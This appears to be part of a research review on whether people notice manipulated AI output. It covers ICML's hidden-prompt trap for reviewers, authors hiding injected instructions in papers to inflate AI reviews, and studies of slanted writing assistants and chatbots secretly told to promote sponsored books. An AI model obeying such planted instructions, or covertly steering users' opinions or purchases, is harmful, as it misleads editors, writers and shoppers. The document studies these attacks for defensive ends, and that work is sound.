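The method, from Rao, Kumar and colleagues' *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), relies on the organizers drawing the paper's phrase at random. Suppose a human-written review happens to contain 5 phrases from a dictionary of 100,000. The organizers drew the phrase without knowledge of the review, so the chance that it is one of those 5 is 5 in 100,000, whatever the reviewer's style. Ordinary detectors of AI text look for a machine-like style, so they can repeatedly and wrongly flag a person who naturally writes that way.

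Adding up these chances over a whole conference gives a limit on the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of wrongly accusing even one person:

family-wise error rate ≤ (dictionary phrases found across all human-written reviews) / (size of the dictionary)

A phrase that occurs in ten reviews counts ten times toward the total. If the total is too high, the method sets aside the reviews and phrases that produce the most coincidences. It does this before checking which phrase belonged to which paper, so the choice can't be biased against anyone.

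The number of false accusations depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. Rao and colleagues tested a dictionary of 1,000 technical terms on 28,028 reviews from another conference, ICLR 2024, in which they had planted nothing. A randomly chosen term appeared in 0.4% of the reviews, which would have meant about 110 false accusations without further correction. With a dictionary of about 110,000 invented citations of the form "Kunz et al. (2018)", they made no false accusations and still caught at least 92 of the 100 model-written reviews they had mixed in.

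With a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, planting only one per paper would have left ICML with too high a risk of false accusations. If each of the 53,000 reviews contained one dictionary phrase by chance, ICML could expect 53,000/170,000, or about 0.3, false accusations. Requiring two phrases makes a chance match far less likely. If each review contained seven dictionary phrases (a number chosen for illustration), the probability that it matched both of its paper's phrases would be about (7/170,000)², or 1 in 590 million, and the risk of any false match across all 53,000 reviews would be about 1 in 11,000. The organizers put the actual risk at 1 in 10,000.

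Practically all 795 reviews can therefore safely be treated as cases where a reviewer left planted text in the review they submitted. The reviews don't show whether the reviewer noticed the text, so someone who found a phrase odd and left it in counts the same as someone who missed it.

### How many drafts there were

Calculating a miss rate also requires the number of planted phrases that reviewers removed, which nobody knows. In the organizers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. If models followed it exactly 80% of the time in practice, the 795 flagged reviews imply at least 795/0.8, or about 994, model-written drafts. The miss rate would then depend entirely on the actual number of drafts.

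| Model-written drafts under the ban | Drafts containing both phrases, at 80% | Share of these submitted with both phrases | Survival of each single phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 50% | 70% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 10% | 32% |

The last column assumes that the two phrases survive independently. Its values are higher because a review escaped detection if it lost either phrase. With 2,000 drafts, half of the planted pairs would have lost at least one phrase even though reviewers kept 70% of the individual phrases.

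Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about the number of AI drafts in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, a survey of 1,486 people involved in reviewing for ICML 2026. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a model. If reviewers who used a model did so for every review, that would be about 12,000 reviews. But the most common uses among all reviewers were polishing their own text and understanding the paper, and neither produces a draft for the reviewer to approve.

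The researchers also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. For papers under the ban, it classed only 52.2% of reviews as human-written. That figure doesn't show how many reviews were AI drafts either, because detectors often mistake a polished human review for a machine-written one. When a reviewer pastes in only their own notes for polishing, the hidden instruction never reaches the model.

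The survey allows a rough guess at how often the planted pairs survived. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of reviewers reported using a model and 16.2% reported having it draft an outline or part of a review. If model users under the ban drafted equally often, about 2,100 of their reviews began as a model's draft, and a little under half of the planted pairs survived. The same calculation gives a survival rate of about 22% for the permissive group, where the software flagged 2.9% of about 34,000 reviews without penalty. Both estimates rely on people's own reports of breaking rules, and an outline may never have contained the phrases, so both could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

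Even with an exact count of drafts, we wouldn't know how many reviewers noticed something. Someone who rewrites the draft in their own words, or takes only three points from it, may delete a planted phrase without finding it suspicious. Some of the 795 reviewers may also have done more than copy and paste, since some planted phrases survive paraphrasing. When Rao and colleagues had a second model paraphrase the reviews, 94% to 100% of the invented citations and 81% to 95% of the technical terms survived, depending on the model, but a prescribed opening sentence never did.

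A conference could get much better data by hosting a model for its reviewers and keeping the drafts, as several survey respondents proposed. Comparing each draft with the submitted review would show what the reviewer changed, but someone would have to ask the reviewer why.

### Careless reviewers and bland phrases

The people ICML caught are probably less careful than the average approver. They had broken a rule they had agreed to, and Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only some of the most careless uses, where someone uploads the PDF and pastes the answer into the form. The trap was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Anyone who had heard of it could look for the instruction or edit the draft more thoroughly, so the people caught were mainly those who hadn't heard of it or didn't bother.

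However, most of the 506 reviewers caught seem to have written some reviews themselves or edited some drafts enough to remove a phrase. ICML reviewers wrote about five reviews each, and those flagged had an average of 1.6 reviews containing both phrases. Someone who submitted five unedited drafts would be caught about four times if models followed the hidden instructions 80% of the time. Survey respondents who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload, and an approver with too many drafts to read is in a similar position.

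The choice of phrases limits the comparison more. Rao and colleagues wanted planted text that people would not easily notice or remove. One of their designs assembles an ordinary opening from interchangeable parts, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". A clean draft could easily begin that way, so leaving such a phrase in a review is hardly a mistake. The organizers could recognize a planted pair almost with certainty because they knew which two phrases to look for, while a reviewer who didn't know them would have noticed practically nothing unusual.

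An invented citation would have tested reviewers more fairly. The opening "Following Kunz et al. (2018), this paper presents" is a claim about the paper, and someone who had read the paper could find that it was baseless. In Rao and colleagues' tests with white text, models inserted the invented citation 98.6% of the time on average, but the researchers did not test whether people would catch it. ICML's result is good evidence that some experts submit model-written text without changing its wording, but much weaker evidence that they would submit a false statement or an unfairly positive verdict.

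Among reviewers who used a model, 83.7% told Kim and colleagues that they had read and verified its output "very" or "extremely" carefully. The survey excluded people whom ICML had caught, so it can't show whether they would have said the same. Their answers would be of little use anyway, because confidence was a poor predictor of detection in HAT-Lab.

### Reviewers who found the instructions at NeurIPS

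NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, used the same method later in 2026. Its handbook forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with unsanctioned language models (NeurIPS, 2026). According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the planted phrases included "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper".

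Some reviewers spotted these instructions. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers from PDF to Word before reviewing them, which made some of the hidden text visible. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the copy of her own paper that the organizers had prepared for reviewers.

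Both found the instruction by looking at the source document, not by sensing that something was wrong with a model's draft. For the purchasing officer, the equivalent would be opening the supplier's email in a program that displays white text. That can work very well, but it depends on the format and on someone looking at the source. Agents are useful largely because they save people from doing that.

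A reviewer who spots a hidden instruction can still take the wrong action. Auer assumed that the paper's authors had planted the instruction and initially rejected the paper. The assumption was reasonable, because NeurIPS explicitly prohibits authors from attempting prompt injection. Auer withdrew the objection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading a Reddit discussion. The organizing committee told The Transmitter that it was replying to every reviewer who reported a prompt and asking them not to penalize the paper. Reviewers who rejected a paper without mentioning the prompt would not have received that message.

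Rao and colleagues tried asking a model to look for hidden text, but this was not a reliable alternative. GPT-4o identified between 3% and 19% of the planted instructions, depending on the type. Even after identifying an instruction, GPT-4o sometimes followed it when asked for a review. Current models may do considerably better, and several ICML survey respondents thought newer models could get around the trap.

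The Transmitter's article, published about a week before ICML met in July 2026, includes no count of flagged NeurIPS reviews. The committee declined to discuss the prompts in detail because doing so would make them less effective. If the phrases really were identical in every paper, any count would need more careful treatment than ICML's, because many human reviewers might write "The claims of the paper" and the statistical guarantee depends on drawing the phrases at random.

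### Objections to the trap

Reviewers are mostly volunteers, and Auer's main objection is that a trap presuming bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Atito called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers because they are the visible point of failure. Both would presumably accept that some reviewers misuse models, but neither thinks catching them fixes peer review.

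Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and helped develop the method, told The Transmitter that the response there had been "overwhelming support". Shah said people were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated reviews without any effort. Agarwal and colleagues also appeal to trust, but they say reviewers breached it by breaking their promise. They say they did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions, and that some of the people they caught wrote to accept responsibility.

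The practical objection, that reviewers can easily avoid the mechanism, is harder to answer. Respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey who praised the mechanism also called it "already obsolete" for this reason, and the organizers had conceded the point when they announced the results. The organizers could still reasonably argue that a method that catches few people but almost never flags an innocent reviewer is better than an AI-text detector, which might wrongly flag hundreds at a conference of this size.

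These objections matter less for a company that wants to know how carefully its staff read an agent's drafts. It could tell everyone that some drafts contain planted test phrases, choose phrases that a careful reader ought to catch, and use the results to improve the process instead of punishing people.

### Authors who ask for a good review

Authors can use the same technique to improve their chances. *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, a post on a statistics blog, traces the idea to a social media post from November 2024 and a research paper from that December, both meant to expose the weakness. By July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei had found hidden requests for positive reviews in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1135* lists at least 17 such preprints, with lead authors from 14 institutions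 in eight countries. Some of the requests were in white text or tiny fonts.

This planted instruction is closer to a real attack than ICML's phrases because it changes the review's verdict. An honest reviewer who asked a model for a first draft would get one more favorable than the paper deserved, and might then submit it to the editor.

A recent case suggests that some authors have considered the human reader too. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, searched a preprint's PDF for the word "Ignore", zoomed in on the result, and found an instruction hidden in a figure in tiny type that matched the color of the graph. The instruction was to write "a balanced but ultimately good review", according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). A review with a few criticisms would arouse less suspicion than pure praise. The text box was missing from the version in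 the journal, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, but the publisher has since retracted the paper. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors confirmed inserting the instruction.

Rao and colleagues had a model review each of 50 random ICLR 2024 submissions with and without a hidden line asking for a rating of 9 or 10 out of 10. The hidden line raised the average rating from 7.0 to 8.24. For 50 papers that ICLR had rejected, it raised the average from 6.96 to 8.6. Both averages stayed below 9, so the model often didn't fully comply.

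A rough estimate from those figures suggests that an editor could infer little from the rating alone. If the reported margins are standard errors, as the researchers' text describes them, ratings varied by about 1.7 points from paper to paper. A shift of 1.24 points then corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.7. With a cutoff that flagged the most favorable 10% of clean reviews, an editor would catch only about 28% of the manipulated ones. The model's ordinary ratings didn't help identify bad papers either, since rejected papers received almost the same average rating as the random sample.

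An editor who reads the full review, not just its rating, might notice praise that the paper's results don't support. But authors can raise ratings without a hidden instruction. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, did so by rewording only the abstract, without changing the science. The strongest version added 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. It took about five minutes and $1 per paper. Searching the file for hidden commands, as Brown did, would find nothing, because this is judgment manipulation, not injection. Gal describes the changes as hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

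Several conferences now prohibit authors from hiding instructions in their papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) notes that ICLR 2026 classifies the practice as research misconduct. Such rules may deter authors who can be identified from the file, but they don't help an editor recognize a review that hidden instructions have already influenced.

Gal warns that inflated reviews could push editors from rejection towards acceptance. Neither Gal's ratings nor those of Rao and colleagues measure how often an editor would notice, and the indirect evidence is not encouraging. ICML's area chairs, whose role is closest to an editor's, oversee reviews and recommend decisions. They tended to rate longer reviews as better. Longer reviews may simply be better, but Kim and colleagues cite a NeurIPS 2022 experiment in which evaluators preferred reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding anything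 useful.

They also cite an earlier conference experiment in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. Those reviewers had the whole paper and were expected to find faults. An editor reading an inflated review usually has less time for the paper and less reason to look for a fault that the review doesn't mention.

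## Writers who approve AI text that shifts their stated opinion

In several large experiments, many people approved AI drafts that made them sound surer of their opinions than they were, or that left out the point they cared about most. Many also wrote with slanted AI suggestions and found nothing wrong with them. These problems should be easier to spot than an inflated review of a paper, because people already know their own opinions, while an editor needs to know something about the paper.

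The experiments by Röttger and colleagues, described first, involved no attacker, so they show how much distortion people let through in drafts no one had tampered with. Jakesch, Williams-Ceci and their colleagues gave writing assistants hidden instructions to favor one side of a debate. That is close to content steering, except that the instructions came from whoever ran the assistant, not from a document it had read.

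### Paragraphs that sound surer than their writers

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults for their views on three political propositions each, such as making COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's own paragraph. The writers had to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then say which version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

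This is fairly close to approving an agent's draft. The person supplies the material, the AI writes the draft, and the person can edit or reject it. These writers had an advantage over most approvers because they had written their opinion in their own words a few minutes earlier.

Writers edited the AI paragraph in only 23% of cases, and usually just slightly. They preferred the AI version outright in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. They had already finished their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI version simply to save effort. When they preferred the AI version, they said about half the time that it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

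About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. Excluding cases where writers had preferred their own version, the AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. The paragraphs also seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that AI assistance made those impressions less accurate. This suggests that the AI did more than bring out strong opinions that clumsy writing had hidden. AI assistance raised apparent confidence by about 18 points for writers whose own paragraphs had sounded unusually hesitant, but by fewer than 3 for those who already sounded confident. Some of that gap is probably regression to the mean, since a paragraph that happens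 to get low ratings will tend to be followed by one with higher ratings.

Most writers did not want AI assistance to make them seem more extreme. On average, they rated the acceptability of this effect at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer.

A shift of 4.5 points is small for any one paragraph, and a writer could reasonably decide not to fix it. But it matters for an approver because it was still there after the writers had checked the text. Their edits were so few and small that the results hold whether or not the analysis includes them.

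AI doesn't always shift stated opinions in this direction. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among those who relied heavily on a model. These people had chosen to rely on it, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with. The task may also explain the difference from the result of Röttger and colleagues, whose models were always given a stance to express.

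Abdulhai and colleagues also give an example of a much bigger change. A student had argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready". A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits" and kept the conclusion without the "perhaps", so the reason now contradicts the conclusion. The student never had to approve this version. One careful reading would probably have caught the contradiction, but a paragraph that is only a little too confident gives a reviewer no contradiction to notice.

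### Disclaimers, prompts and filters

Röttger and colleagues wanted to know whether writers were unaware that AI distorts their opinions or accepted the distortion to get better prose. They repeated the experiment with 669 new writers and showed about three-quarters of them a pop-up disclaimer. These writers had to acknowledge it before editing and again before choosing a version. The disclaimer described effects that earlier writers had disliked (such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme"), effects they had welcomed, or both.

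None of the disclaimers significantly changed how often writers edited the AI paragraphs or preferred them outright. Without a disclaimer, writers edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred 57.8% outright. However, with 154 to 185 writers in each disclaimer group and three paragraphs per writer, a change of five percentage points in the editing rate could easily have gone undetected.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of possible distortions probably doesn't explain why writers prefer AI text. That seems right, but a writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still not see that a particular paragraph does. The disclaimer was the same for faithful and distorted paragraphs, so it couldn't help writers tell them apart. HAT-Lab's interrupting alerts, which made people notice manipulation more often, appeared at the manipulated output itself.

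The researchers then tried to fix the drafts before writers saw them, in an experiment with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. All the AI paragraphs now came from bullet points, which had produced the strongest exaggeration. Without intervention, the AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. A 113-word addition to the prompt, which explained the problem and told the model to preserve the writer's stance, reduced this to 6.2 points. The reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and even a real reduction of that size would have left most of the exaggeration.

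A more elaborate method, called reranking, worked better. The researchers used the earlier readers' ratings to train two reward models, which are models that score text. One predicted the stance readers would see in an AI paragraph. The other used the bullet points to predict the stance they would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. The AI wrote several candidates, and for each one the system calculated

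δ = |predicted stance of the AI paragraph − 50| − |predicted stance of the writer's paragraph − 50|

A stance of 50 is neutral, so a positive δ means the AI paragraph seems more extreme than the writer's own. The system chose the candidate with the smallest difference, counting exaggeration about one and a half times as heavily as moderation because more writers had objected to exaggeration.

Reranking cut the exaggeration to 3.4 points, less than half its previous level. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph outright fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The selected paragraphs also lost about a quarter of the AI's advantage in apparent confidence and clarity. Readers' impressions of these qualities are closely related, so it is hard to remove one without affecting the others.

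This is a problem for anyone who relies on approval as a check, because the draft approvers like best may be the one that represents them less accurately.

The recipient may not notice the shift either. In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, the AI paragraphs that differed most from the writers' own were clearly more persuasive than those originals, while AI paragraphs that differed little had no detectable advantage. The measure of difference covered 20 qualities, including clarity, so the extra persuasion may come largely from better writing. Even so, a reader who finds a text unusually convincing is unlikely to ask whether its sender meant it.

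### Telling an attacker's slant from ordinary exaggeration

Suppose an injected instruction shifted a political paragraph another 4.5 points towards one side. If the writer already agreed with that side, the steered draft would overstate their view by about 9 points, compared with about 4.5 for a clean draft. If they disagreed, the attack would roughly cancel the usual exaggeration, and the steered draft could end up closer to their real opinion than the clean one. A writer checking it against their own view would then have less to object to than usual.

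These are averages, and individual drafts vary a lot. The reward models' errors give a rough idea of how hard it is to detect the slant in a single draft. On new text, the model that rated AI paragraphs was off by 6.15 points on average, and the one that worked from bullet points was off by 9.28. If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the difference between the two predictions has a standard deviation of about 14 points. A slant of 4.5 points then gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.3. A checker that flagged 10% of clean drafts would catch about 17% of the steered ones, and at any cutoff the hit rate would exceed the false-alarm rate by at most about 13 percentage points.

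Human writers probably wouldn't detect a slant this small much better than the software does. They know their own opinion better than software can infer it from bullet points, but each writer has only their own impression of the text and already knows what they meant, whereas the reward models predicted an average over many readers. A slant of 30 points would be easier to detect, and the software could catch about 80% of those drafts at the same false-alarm rate.

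A company that could compare many drafts would have a better chance of detecting an attacker's slant. Ordinary exaggeration pushes people further in the direction they already lean, so it should roughly cancel out across a group with evenly divided opinions, while an attacker's slant would add up because it always points the same way. With the same error figures, about 80 steered drafts would usually be enough to reveal a consistent 4.5-point shift. But the company would need a record of what the writers thought beforehand, and an attacker who poisons a single document may influence only one draft.

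Peer review has a similar problem. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 gave scores a full point higher on average than human reviews. In Rao and colleagues' test, a hidden request for a good rating raised scores by not much more than that. An editor who sees a generous AI review could therefore attribute much of its generosity to AI reviewers' usual leniency rather than to a hidden instruction.

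### Assistants with hidden instructions to take a side

In an earlier experiment, researchers slanted the text on purpose, and much more heavily. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions word by word.

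The software put an instruction before the participant's text to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. It added a similar instruction before the last sentence, because the model otherwise tended to argue for the other side when participants did so strongly. Participants never saw either instruction. Of the full sentences the assistant suggested, 86% supported the intended side.

In this experiment, people wrote and reviewed at the same time, so it is less like approving a finished draft than Röttger and colleagues' experiment is. They wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and accepted only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Even so, they were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue for the assistant's side. Haste explains some of this, as the effect was largest among those who finished in under 160 seconds. But it was still substantial among people who spent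 four to six minutes on a post of about five sentences.

Most participants did not object to the slant. When the assistant's suggestions supported the side they already favored, only 10% disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". When the suggestions supported the opposite side, 30% disagreed, but more than half agreed. This suggests that the purchasing officer who already likes supplier A would be a particularly poor judge of a memo slanted towards A.

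The question is an imperfect measure of noticing because participants had to give one answer about whether the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and suggestions can be reasonable without being balanced. No participant used a balanced assistant, so it isn't clear how many would have called one unbalanced. The higher figure among people who disagreed with the assistant may partly reflect dislike of its arguments rather than better detection.

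The assistant also seemed to change what people thought. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar-sized effect in the other direction.

### A shift in opinion that warnings did not prevent

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions favored such testing. Others read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing alone, and a control group had no help.

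On a five-point scale, people who used the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the control group. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so new arguments alone don't seem to explain the shift. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. This group was not random. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none would have been less favorable to testing from the start, which makes the shift harder to dismiss.

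A writer's opinion may shift even when the text contains none of the assistant's words. This is a serious problem for an approver, who would normally count a rejected suggestion as a success.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. With this earlier record, the researchers didn't have to rely, as Jakesch and colleagues had, on people's memory of what they used to think.

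According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of participants who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Dolan reports that most also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The questions are worded nearly the same as in the 2023 experiment and have the same weakness, but participants gave similar answers with newer models and more divisive topics.

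In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others right after. Neither warning reduced the shift in participants' opinions. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected the early warning to work because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

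Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. Dolan describes an explicit statement that the tool was biased, while Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. This matters because a writer who knows only that an assistant is biased still has to work out the direction of the bias. The failure of the later explanation is more troubling, because people who had finished writing and knew the suggestions had been slanted still did not return to their earlier opinion.

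More specific information can change what writers do, but not necessarily in the right way. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) showed people in India and the United States a chart of an AI's supposed values on subjects such as religion and security. People who saw the chart took 20% less of their essay from the AI on average. But most of the AI's suggestions had nothing to do with those values, so people were mainly using less AI text rather than filtering out the biased parts. The experiment had only 149 participants and did not measure whether their opinions changed. A "Sponsored" label in shopping is more specific still, because it marks the individual item.

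### Why the text gets through

Writers may approve slanted text because they don't notice the slant, or because they notice it but like the text enough to accept it. The text may also change the opinion they are checking it against, so that it matches what they think by the time they approve it. All three can be true of the same person, but they call for different remedies. Pointing out the slant should help writers who miss it but will do little for those who don't mind it. Writers whose opinion has changed need a record of what they thought before.

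The answers about balance fit the first explanation best. So does the difference between 10% and 30%, since readers have less reason to notice a slant they agree with. Interviews give some idea of how people miss a slant. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then played back each session and asked them what they had been thinking. Participants judged suggestions mainly by whether they agreed with them. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

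Reviewers can't reliably detect slant by checking whether they agree with a text, because that doesn't show them what the text leaves out. The purchasing officer could agree with each statement about supplier A's reliability without remembering that price was supposed to matter more.

Bhat and colleagues also analyzed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds of that topic appearing in the words they wrote themselves were 1.65 times as high. Part of this association probably arose because the assistant continued people's text and would often have picked up topics they had already raised. But people were randomly assigned a favorable or a critical assistant, and the two groups also wrote about different things.

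There is reasonable evidence for the second explanation too. Heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment more often reported that the essay was not in their voice, yet they submitted it. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants admitted that they had "deviated from my original neutral stance" and added, "but I was fine with it". This person felt in control because they could always have taken the text back.

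Röttger and colleagues' results only partly support the idea that writers knowingly accept some exaggeration in return for clarity. Writers did prefer confident prose, and fewer of them wanted the AI version when reranking toned it down. But writers who knowingly accepted exaggeration would presumably choose the AI paragraph because it was better written, and about half the time, those who preferred it said that it reflected their opinion better. They may have been rewarding fluent writing without realizing that it represented their opinion less accurately.

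*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a clearer case of people who noticed something and did not act on it. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and chose the better one. In four trials each, they then saw the answer they had rejected presented as their choice and were asked to justify it. They detected only 9% of these swaps at the time. Eleven people caught at least one. Nine others caught none but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of these nine may have noticed and kept quiet, and others may have worked it out only when the questionnaire made them think about it.

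Wu's method comes from research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced a choice you made. This research is also relevant to the third explanation, that the reviewer's standard changes. For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues had people fill in a survey on 12 political issues during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Using sleight of hand, the researchers stuck a slip with altered answers over the originals, so that people appeared to support the opposing coalition. They then asked participants to explain some of these answers.

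Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed. Those who made corrections thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected tampering. Afterwards, participants' voting intentions had moved an average of 16 points out of 100 towards the altered answers, compared with about 2 points in a group whose answers were not altered.

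Other experiments have not found such a broad change. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, secretly moved people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump towards the middle. When the survey was on paper, participants corrected 12% of the altered ratings they discussed. In a larger online version, they corrected 41%. Most participants in the paper version readily explained why they were so open-minded, but their views of each candidate's competence did not change. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident in altered answers, even when they hadn't detected the alteration, so they seem to have kept some of their original opinion.

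All these participants thought they were looking at their own answers. An approver knows that a machine wrote the draft and has less reason to defend it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' results are better evidence that AI text can shift the opinion a reviewer checks the draft against, because their participants knew that an AI was making the suggestions. These results can also explain why a warning fails. If people have already changed their minds, telling them that the assistant was biased gives them no reason to think the text misrepresents them.

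How this happens is still unclear. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or recall the assistant's arguments more easily. Slow persuasion doesn't explain the shift well, at least in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, where the slant already appeared in people's first sentence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade. However, Strandberg and colleagues cite an earlier choice-blindness experiment in which changes in political attitudes lasted at least a week.

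How much each explanation matters probably depends on the task. When an assistant interrupts people who are still forming an opinion, there seems to be a serious danger that the standard they judge its text by will shift. Röttger and colleagues' writers had already given a rating, listed their reasons and written a paragraph, so their standard was probably firmer, although nobody measured it again afterwards. It seems more likely that they approved the text because they didn't notice the change in opinion and liked the prose.

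Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, which should protect the original idea and leaves a record to compare the draft with. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study also had such a record, but most still approved the exaggerated version unchanged.

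## Shoppers steered by a chatbot towards sponsored products

The writers in those experiments could compare the AI's text with an opinion they already held. People who ask a chatbot which product to buy usually have no such opinion, because they want help forming one. The purchasing officer is in much the same position, having asked for a recommendation instead of comparing the quotes by hand.

Secret promotion is a close proxy for content steering because in both, the user gets the help they asked for, but a third party's goal shapes it. The answer need not contain anything false, and an honest assistant might well have recommended the same product. The two also overlap in practice, as Microsoft showed when it traced instructions companies had planted in assistants' memories to ready-made tools marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

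*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how often people notice this kind of promotion. Unlike HAT-Lab, the experiment included a group of people who got nearly clean answers.

### A bookshop where a fifth of the books were sponsored

The study recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. They browsed a catalog of 5,495 real Kindle titles, taken from readers' lists of the best books of the last two decades, and chose one to receive after the study. Each time a chatbot searched the catalog, it got five books, and the software randomly marked one of them as sponsored. Sponsored books were thus no better or worse than the others on average, so shoppers unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time. A person reviewing an AI draft has no such baseline, because nobody sees the draft the AI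 would have written without the injected instructions.

The study had five groups of about 400 people each. The first used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The second used a chatbot that listed the sponsored book first but showed only the catalog's descriptions. The third group's chatbot wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to promote the sponsored book strongly and never mention the sponsorship. The fourth group's chatbot promoted sponsored books just as strongly, but participants got a warning that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared next to each one. The fifth group's chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

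| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuading, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuading, with hidden intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

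Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled it. Each participant in the chat groups used one of five models: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2. In the group whose chatbot persuaded openly, the share ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5, but with about 80 people per model, the differences could be due to chance.

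The increase of 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot also makes Wang, Wang and colleagues' results with simulated shoppers more believable. This increase among real people is about as large as the smallest increase in those simulations, although the two setups differ a lot.

### Few people noticed, but most of those knew which book

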